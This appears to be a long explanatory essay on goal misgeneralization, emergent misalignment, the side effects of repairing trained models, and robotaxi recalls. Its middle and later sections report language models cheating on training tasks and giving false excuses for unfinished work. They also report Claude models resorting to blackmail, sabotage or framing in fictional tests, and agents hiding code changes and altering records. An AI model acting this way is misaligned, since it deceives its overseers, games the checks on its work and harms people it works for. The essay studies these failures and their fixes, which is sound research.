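The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

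The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It seemed to have learned to move right.

A goal of reaching the end wall would explain this behavior equally well, so the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent stood at the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The same training run had therefore produced two different proxy goals, moving right for the agent and reaching the wall for the critic.

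When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent skipped the coin far less often in the tests, and larger shares reduced this further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level. Their agent learned to fetch coins from anywhere in the level, including the first four-fifths, where it had never seen one.

Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They widened the area where the cheese could appear, but the mouse kept relying on location until that area was quite large. But developers may not always need to supply the right answers. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved. It received no reward information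 in those levels and still came to pursue the coin.

A goal can misgeneralize without anyone rearranging the environment, because the agent's own actions can create unfamiliar conditions. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which were worth no points but protected it. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. Then they let it run for 200 steps. Later in these longer runs, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

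This agent's behaviour fell between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields, so a learned goal can be partly right. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

### Why training cannot choose

On every original CoinRun level, getting the coin and running to the right-hand end earn the same reward. Another million such levels would not help distinguish the two goals, because an agent with either one would score equally well on all of them.

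Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training condition but very different behaviour elsewhere. If a training method could return any agent that does as well as possible in training, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

One example is a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where a developer would most want help.

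The theorem shows only what may happen, and real training methods are biased towards some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues expect a model to learn a proxy goal when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal, or when it offers more frequent signs of progress. These biases are hard to predict in detail. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. Their agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red objects.

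### Three features and five corrections

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for collecting each parcel due out today, and it can read the due date from the barcode. During training, all due parcels have a red sticker and lie near the door. No other parcel has a sticker or lies near the door.

If each of the three features can count for collecting a parcel but never against it, eighteen rules fit the training data perfectly. They include "collect what is near the door", "collect what is due and has a sticker" and "collect anything with at least two of the three features". The table shows one possible history, in which the developers correct each failure and the robot then learns another rule that fits all the data so far.

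| What the robot does wrong | Rule it had learned | Rules left after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a due parcel with a sticker at the back | Near the door | 13 |
| Takes a parcel with a sticker from the back that isn't due | Has a sticker | 8 |
| Leaves a due parcel without a sticker at the back | Due and has a sticker | 3 |
| Takes a parcel without a sticker from near the door that isn't due | Due or near the door | 2 |
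| Takes a parcel with a sticker from near the door that isn't due | Due, or both of the other features | 1 |

Each correction removes only the rules that give the wrong answer for that parcel. The rule "has a sticker" remains after the first correction because that parcel had a sticker. Someone watching the failures might think the robot had five separate faults, but it had only one rule at a time, and every wrong rule except the last was wrong about more than one kind of parcel.

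Two well-chosen examples would have been enough. A due parcel at the back without a sticker shows that being due is sufficient. A parcel near the door with a sticker that isn't due shows that location and sticker don't suffice, even together. Only the intended rule gets both right. Two examples would also be enough with thirty correlated features instead of three, although thirty could combine in more than a billion ways. But the developers would have to know which features to separate, and a neural network can learn rules far stranger than these eighteen.

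### Searching for examples that separate the goals

In practice, training can end with a score slightly below the best possible, so one example may not be enough to rule out a goal, as it is in the table. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could therefore leave the proxy goal in place.

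Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove this and propose a remedy. An agent's *regret* on a level is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible there. In minimax-regret training, the agent trains on levels chosen by a second program, the adversary, which keeps looking for levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary gives it more of those. If the adversary always finds the worst levels and training gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent's expected reward will be within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels.

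They tested the idea in three small grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In two worlds, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough. If developers feed failures back into training at their natural frequency, a failure that happens once in a thousand uses would make up 0.1% of the data, too little for ordinary training in any of the three worlds.

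When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked if 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method worked in all three worlds even when only 1 in 100,000 were, but it relied on an algorithm that solved every level exactly to find the best possible reward, which is impossible for most real tasks. A more realistic version used the highest reward the agent had achieved so far on each level. In the world where the agent had to collect keys and open chests, one such method did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high reward on them, and the adversary's estimate of how far the agent fell short was too low.

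The method searches for failures on the developers' behalf, but it can find only those that appear in the levels available to it. When training included no distinguishing levels, it worked only if the adversary could create them by editing other levels. It also needs a reward that is correct in unusual situations, which designers are least likely to have thought about.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

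Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history. They trained 298 small agents to find objects in mazes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different target objects. The targets came in three colours and four shapes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials of each, and some objects had shapes that no agent had encountered before.

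The agents mostly behaved consistently in these tests, though nothing in their training required it. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score based on three-quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

They then built a model that simulates how training changes the value of each colour and shape, with 57 settings shared by all the agents. Given only an agent's training history, it identified the agent's more frequent choice 87.7% of the time, or 79.0% excluding trials in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the settings, but this probably overstates the model's accuracy only slightly, since its main measure of error rose by about 1% on training histories not used for fitting. A version that used only the last stage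 of training was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the full model.

Agents kept earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, the old goal could also interfere with learning the new one. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross learned to value crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross, probably because going for red already earned the reward. So extra training may strengthen a proxy goal if the proxy still predicts the reward.

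This is encouraging for anyone hoping to predict wrong goals before deployment, but the mazes are a very favourable case. Brown and Young knew every feature that could matter and could train hundreds of agents to fit their model. They used one network design and trained each agent only once.

### Language models that learn too broad a lesson

Language models sometimes generalize much more broadly from training than the examples require. In *emergent misalignment*, further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas. For instance, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes might start giving harmful advice about other subjects. Brown and Young cite work on this by Betley, Tan and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied models that learned to cheat on their training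 tasks and then misbehaved more widely.

These cases involve the same ambiguity as goal misgeneralization, though they aren't pure examples of it because the training examples or the reward were already bad. "Write insecure code" and "do harm" both fit a set of insecure programs, so the examples can't determine which one a model learns.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how narrow training changes a model's internal activity. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions. One would expect this if a single shift caused many different failures, though overlap alone doesn't prove it. The researchers also tried several training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad damage, but found no strong example.

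However, the damage varied across questions, and the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. It would be inaccurate to describe such a model as pursuing a single wrong goal everywhere.

Everyday misbehaviour is even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post based mostly on work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that stop before finishing a task and give nonsensical excuses. The models may have learned to aim for work that looks finished because training rewarded it. They may also just be unreliable on long tasks. The author found it hard to tell whether the models "believed" their excuses.

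### Wrong goals or inconsistency

Some researchers think capable models will fail mostly through inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour over many runs of the same task, and variance is how much the runs differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model always fails in the same way.

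Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between runs. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question, on tasks that included science questions, programming jobs and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short runs of the same task. The long runs were less consistent, although their average scores were similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent, and perhaps less. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

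Critics doubt that the measurements support this. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one and that the paper switches between the two.

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's expected squared error that comes from variance, can be high even when the model has a stable goal. Suppose a model's code passes a test with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the expected squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² comes from bias and p(1 − p) from variance, so the error-incoherence is p. If the code fails in one run out of ten, the error-incoherence is 0.9, whatever the reason for the failure. An agent with the stable goal of making its work look finished might do the job honestly nine times and cheat the tenth time, when it gets stuck, and its error-incoherence would still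 be 0.9. Conversely, a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time has an error-incoherence of 0, but it may simply have learned a false fact.

Other critics accept the measurements but dispute the interpretation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are compatible with other conclusions. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that "incoherence" covers at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

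The evidence that language models are inconsistent is nonetheless good. The models in the paper date from 2025, but Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency on repeated tasks in agents released as late as mid-2026. Most clear demonstrations of a stable wrong goal come from small agents in environments built to produce one, and Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples reveal little about how common the problem is. But inconsistent results don't rule out a proxy goal, since an agent may pursue one clumsily.

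Random errors and errors caused by a proxy goal need different repairs. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 20% of runs, at random. A majority vote over five independent runs is wrong only 5.8% of the time. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that combining several runs made errors less incoherent. If a proxy goal causes the wrong answer, all five runs may give it. In that case voting doesn't help, and the developers need training examples where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different answers.

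### What happens to the stock of bugs

A programmer looking for a broken part in the CoinRun agent would not find one. The agent still jumps, dodges and navigates as well as ever, but it uses these skills to pursue the wrong goal.

This makes it unclear what N, the number of faults in the depletion argument, should count. It could count wrong goals, in which case the CoinRun agent has one, or the levels the agent gets wrong, which can be generated without limit. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound also assumes that removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged. With a proxy goal, the failures share a cause, so one good correction can remove many at once. Their number may then drop suddenly instead of falling slowly as k/t. Developers who find the right examples can do much better than the software record suggests, while those who correct the wrong features may keep seeing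 new failures, as in the warehouse.

Improving the model's general capability may not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions and then scores them. Better predictions reduce failures due to incompetence, but they also make the agent more effective at bringing about the wrong outcome if its scores favour that outcome. For example, a more skilful CoinRun agent would survive more levels and run past more coins.

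There is also no obvious limit to how many proxy goals a model could learn. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She always met her friends in restaurants, so it learned to book restaurants instead of whatever she preferred. It made no mistakes before the pandemic, so there was nothing to collect and fix, but afterwards every restaurant booking was wrong for the same reason. Training data contain countless conditions that never vary, and any of them could become part of the goal a model learns. Shah and colleagues suggest changing these conditions one at a time and counting how often the wrong goal appears. For a trained model, that count may be the nearest available substitute for N.

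## What a fix does to a trained model

A programmer can fix the label printer's missing length check with one line that cuts names off at 64 characters. Shorter names print exactly as before, and anyone who reads the line can see why. A developer can't fix a model that misses a case of pneumonia this way, because the model's answers all depend on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing the weights to correct one answer can alter many others.

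### One weight, many answers

Suppose a tiny spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message and blocks the message if the total is above 1. "Free" has a weight of 0.7 and "trial" has 0.2, so an advert for a "free trial" scores 0.9 and gets through. The developer raises the weight of "free" to 0.9, so the advert now scores 1.1 and the filter blocks it.

The same change also blocks adverts for "free pills", whose score rises from 0.95 to 1.15, although nobody had reported them. It also blocks an invitation to a "free lunch", whose score rises from 0.85 to 1.05. A rule that blocked only the phrase "free trial" would have had neither effect. The lost invitation is a *regression*, a failure on something the system handled correctly before an update.

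*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) says a repair should correct the known failures, correct the network's outputs on similar inputs, leave its outputs on dissimilar inputs alone and be quick to compute. The paper's method changes a single layer of the network and guarantees right answers on a chosen list of inputs. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee even this and may introduce new bugs.

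### The repairs available

| Repair | What changes | How far the change spreads | How developers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | A few lines of code | Inputs that reach those lines, and code that relies on them | Read the code and rerun old tests |
| More training examples | All the weights, through retraining | Possibly every answer | Measure accuracy on old and new cases |
| Further fine-tuning | Some or all weights, starting from their current values | Possibly every answer, including its length and style | Test the new skill and the old ones |
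| Weight editing | A few weights, to change one fact | Ideally one fact, but side effects build up | Ask about the fact, rewordings of it and unrelated facts |
| Rule or filter | Code or instructions around the model | Whatever the rule matches, though an instruction may affect other answers too | Look for missed cases and false alarms |
| Abstention | When the model declines to answer | Doubtful cases, including some it would get right | Compare wrong answers avoided with right answers lost |
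| Narrower operating domain | Where, or for whom, the system runs | Everything outside the new limits | Check that the limits hold and count failures inside them |

OpenAI needed several of these repairs for one harmless fault, its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026). ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per answer about 78 times as high as elsewhere. A training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favoured creature words, and the habit spread to answers without that personality.

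OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, which narrowed the operating domain, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI then added an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins to the standing instructions of its coding agent, Codex. This suppresses the habit without removing it, and users can delete the instruction with a short command.

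Rules and filters are the closest thing to a software patch because developers can read them and test them separately, but they can also misfire. The goblin investigation found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter on every creature word would have spoiled good answers. For agents, Pan and colleagues recommend an independent gate that checks each action and cannot be switched off by the agent. They count tightening this gate as a repair, along with retraining, and say developers should retest the affected parts after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

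Abstention, in which a model declines to answer, prevents some errors but also loses some correct answers. If a model declines 500 cases, 300 of which it would have got wrong, it avoids 300 wrong answers and loses 200 right ones. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) treats those lost answers as regressions and sets the threshold for declining so as to limit them. Narrowing the operating domain, as when a company keeps its robotaxis off certain roads, similarly excludes cases the system handled well.

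### Side effects of fine-tuning and editing

Further fine-tuning can do more harm than good. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three language models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. Across six combinations of model and subject, accuracy on the new questions rose by 15 percentage points, but scores on five general tests fell by an average of 28 points. One model's score for following instructions dropped from 71% to 9%.

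The main cause seems to have been that the training answers were short, so the models learned to answer everything briefly. When a user asked for an all-lower-case letter urging a friend to vote, one model replied with a single ordinary sentence. Scores on a multiple-choice test that required no written answer barely changed, so the models had probably kept most of their knowledge.

Shi, Kou and Zhou then had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions and penalised it for departing from its old behaviour on those answers while it learned the new facts. The models learned just as much, and the average loss fell from 28.1 points to 2.4. This is strong evidence that the side effects depend on how developers make the repair. There may still be a limit. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replaying old training data greatly reduces forgetting, but that some remains because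 a model's capacity is limited.

Weight editing aims to be more precise, but its side effects can be harder to see. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With the gentlest method, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change. Anand then asked the model about unedited facts and gave it one correct, one outdated and one misleading document for each. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. The standard checks for editing don't test whether a model can tell good evidence from bad.

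The damage also affects abstention, which relies on a model being right when it is confident. When the model chose between its memory and a document, the error rate among the quarter of choices it was most confident about rose from 21.7% to 34.2% after editing. In three of Anand's five combinations of model and editing method, the MMLU score fell to chance, although the edits still registered as successful.

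Even that success may be due to easy tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) finds that under more realistic conditions, after 1,000 successive edits, the edited facts were right only 9.3% of the time on average across all methods but one. The remaining method reached 40.5%. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) reports that successive edits also damaged code models' performance on unrelated tasks.

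### How often updates break what worked

Suppose a company's assistant handles one case for each of 10,000 customers and gets 9,000 right. An update corrects 400 of the 1,000 failures but breaks 300 of the cases that used to work. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, yet 3% of customers are worse off. If those customers all work in the same trade, they may see the update as a disaster.

Researchers call such a reversal a *negative flip*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, which gives 3% here. Others divide by the cases that were right before, which gives 3.3%. Negative flips happen partly because many answers, like the one for the free lunch invitation, are right by only a small margin, so a slight shift reverses them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that image classifiers become more prone to negative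 flips when an update adds categories.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) has the fullest recent figures. It compares successive versions of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This table covers 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The numbers of newly correct answers are approximate because they are calculated from the reported accuracy gains.

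| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Newly right | Newly wrong | Newly wrong per newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 643 | 217 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 520 | 274 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 428 | 365 | 0.85 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 288 | 234 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 259 | 277 | 1.07 |

In each update, 7% to 12% of all answers went from right to wrong. For Mistral, the figure was 7.8%, or 28% of the answers that had been right before the update.

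I think these figures exaggerate the loss of real ability. The old Mistral model got 826 questions right, and the questions have up to ten options. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, about 240 of those answers were lucky guesses, and a new model that guessed afresh would get about nine in ten of them wrong. That could explain most of the 234 reversals. On school mathematics problems, where guessing rarely works, the update from Qwen 2.5 to 3 made only 2.6% of the previously right answers wrong, while accuracy rose by 3.1 points. But on the same problems, the Mistral update made 23.6% of the previously right answers wrong, while accuracy rose by 12.7 points.

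A single run per question also can't distinguish a reversal from random variation, so Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to 3. The new model did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Among the questions that changed, the typical swing was nine runs out of ten. Randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many deteriorations, but shuffling changes the direction of swings, not their size. Repeated runs can't rule out luck entirely, since a model may pick the same lucky option every time.

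Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. A law firm that upgraded because of the average score might have ended up with a model that was worse at legal questions.

Both studies cover small models, and the rates for today's leading models may be quite different. But leading models have had large reversals too. Cacioli cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

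A company could keep the old model and send it the riskiest cases. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the cases in three of their comparisons. The best warning signal in each comparison caught 29% to 40% of the reversals. Only one comparison showed a clear overall gain, because the old model also got some cases wrong that the new model got right.

### When one correction repairs a whole family

Shared weights can also spread a repair to cases nobody reported, as they did with the adverts for free pills. Conventional patches rarely do this, although Mozilla's redesign of Firefox stopped a whole class of attacks.

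*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, even though the fault had come from code.

The repair probably spread so far because the failures shared a cause. An internal feature associated with toxic characters was more active in all the misaligned models the researchers examined, and turning it down reduced the misbehaviour. But some kinds of misbehaviour stayed above their original levels, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The fault was recent and came from brief training, which may have made it unusually easy to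 undo. The paper warns against assuming that light fine-tuning will fix misalignment in general.

Older faults can be harder to fix. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a fault in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

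In a quite different set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) of these examples improved the model as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples had, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

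A correction can improve behaviour in many other situations if it teaches the reason for the right answer, but one built from near-copies of the failure may fix little else. After training on such near-copies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This kind of repair also makes the test less useful, because a good score is no longer strong evidence of good behaviour in other situations. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript in new simulated settings, after developers had largely fixed the blackmail cases.

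How far a correction spreads also depends on what the model learned earlier. In a toy experiment on the same blog, Anthropic gave models different documents about their intended values, then trained them all on the same examples of cheese preferences. The models then expressed different values on subjects such as art and transport. A developer therefore can't tell from the new examples alone what a model will learn from them.

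### Faults removed minus faults introduced

For any repair, we can write

balance = faults removed − faults introduced

A perfect software patch removes one fault and adds none, which gives it a balance of 1. Real patches do worse, and Brady and colleagues mention that some reliability models assume 0.85. At that rate, a program with 100 faults needs about 118 fixes. One of the OpenBSD models also gave 0.85, but the true figure varies, and most of the failures in Adams's IBM data came from earlier repairs. Brady and colleagues reply that automated tests, which developers can rerun at will, quickly catch new bugs in the code they cover.

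It is often unclear what counts as one fault in a trained model, so cases are easier to count than faults. *NeuRecover* (2022) reports the share of failures that a repair corrects and the share of right answers that it breaks. In nine experiments with image classifiers, developers' usual method of adding failed examples and retraining always raised accuracy. I calculate from the reported rates that it broke 58 to 85 cases for every 100 it corrected. Some of those breaks probably came from retraining itself, since models that differ only in their random seed also disagree on many images.

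Repairs aimed at one type of failure did worse. Retraining six of the classifiers to fix a particular type lowered overall accuracy in two of them. Arachne, a tool that searches for weights to change, lowered it in all six. In the worst case, Arachne corrected 70% of the targeted failures but made 16% of all the previously correct answers wrong, and accuracy fell by 9 points.

Retraining also differs from patching in a way that matters more as a system improves. A patch can introduce a few faults, but the number of patches falls as faults run out. Each retraining puts every right answer at risk, however few failures are left to correct. If a share f of cases currently fail, the share after the next update is

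f·(1 − R) + (1 − f)·B

The two effects cancel when f = B/(R + B). In the example of the company's assistant, R is 40% and B is 3.3%, so repeated updates with the same rates would lower the failure rate from 10% to 7.7% and no further. To reach 0.1% with the same R, the developers would have to keep B to about one right answer in 2,500. In practice, R and B will change from one update to the next, and developers can refuse to release an update that raises the failure rate.

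The evidence supports a positive balance for most broad updates, though per corrected case it is usually smaller than software's 0.85. Narrow repairs without safeguards can have a balance well below zero. When many failures share a cause, one batch of well-chosen examples can remove far more faults than any ordinary patch. Developers appear able to greatly reduce B with methods such as replaying a model's own answers, but they can confirm this only for the abilities they think to test.

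## Robotaxi edge cases and whether the fixes held

Robotaxis are an unusually good case for checking whether repairs last, because a company that recalls vehicles in the United States has to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) what went wrong and what it did about it. A robotaxi recall is usually just a software update. The most detailed recent filings come from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company.

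An *edge case* is a rare situation that a system's design or training handles badly. Most of the edge cases in Waymo's filings involve things that human drivers handle without much thought, such as a stopped school bus or a row of traffic cones.

### Dangerous with nothing broken

Car safety engineering has traditionally dealt with faults, such as a loose wire or a program that crashes. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the danger that arises when a vehicle works exactly as its makers intended but their design did not account for some situation.

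The standard calls the gap in the design a *functional insufficiency*. Either the specification is wrong or incomplete for some situation, or the sensors and software can't perform well enough in it. A *triggering condition* is the situation that turns the gap into dangerous behaviour. For example, a camera that can't see into low sun has an insufficiency, and driving west at sunset triggers it. Such gaps count as faults even though no part has failed.

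ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Engineers must find the unknown dangerous ones, then change the design or restrict where the vehicle drives until the remaining risk is acceptable. This is close to the depletion argument, but the standard doesn't assume that the unknown dangerous situations ever run out, and companies must keep looking for them after release.

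On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and federal investigators named that inattention as the probable cause.

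In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, misclassified the crash as a side impact, and pulled over as designed, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but not when someone is under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, before the fix had been tested much.

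### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars do stop, but they also have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no trouble around school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on too early.

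The cause was therefore a wrong priority. An update to another part of the software exposed it, causing a regression for the passengers and the children. The feature had not changed, but it was receiving different predictions, much as the label printer received longer names when it moved to a new country.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, after a media report of a Waymo car passing a stopped bus in Atlanta on 22 September. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while investigating a rise in such events. They installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, without waiting for the next regular release. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles to cover the fix it had already installed.

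The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, kept recording violations and had 19 by 20 November. According to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of them came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout began on 5 November and took nearly two weeks, so the cars involved may not have had it yet.

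Later violations are harder to explain that way. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports 20 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta by 5 December, and a district spokesperson said the twentieth citation in Austin came after Waymo had announced the fix. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the Austin total was 24.

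The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travelled to and from school, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports Waymo's position that the November changes made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses. That is quite possible. The district's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by people, but a fair comparison would require knowing how often robotaxis and human drivers each came across a stopped bus.

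### A different fault with the same result

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one of the later violations in detail. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

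The wrong priority that Waymo fixed in November doesn't seem to have contributed to this failure. The car stopped and stayed stopped until a worker gave it the wrong answer. A more careful worker would have prevented the failure, and so would better perception, because the software would not have needed to ask. The school district saw the same failure as before, although a programmer would call it a different fault.

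Other violations before the fix may also have had different causes. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the wrong priority, the last on 14 November, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November. The November update also improved other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses, so Waymo evidently knew of more than one thing to improve.

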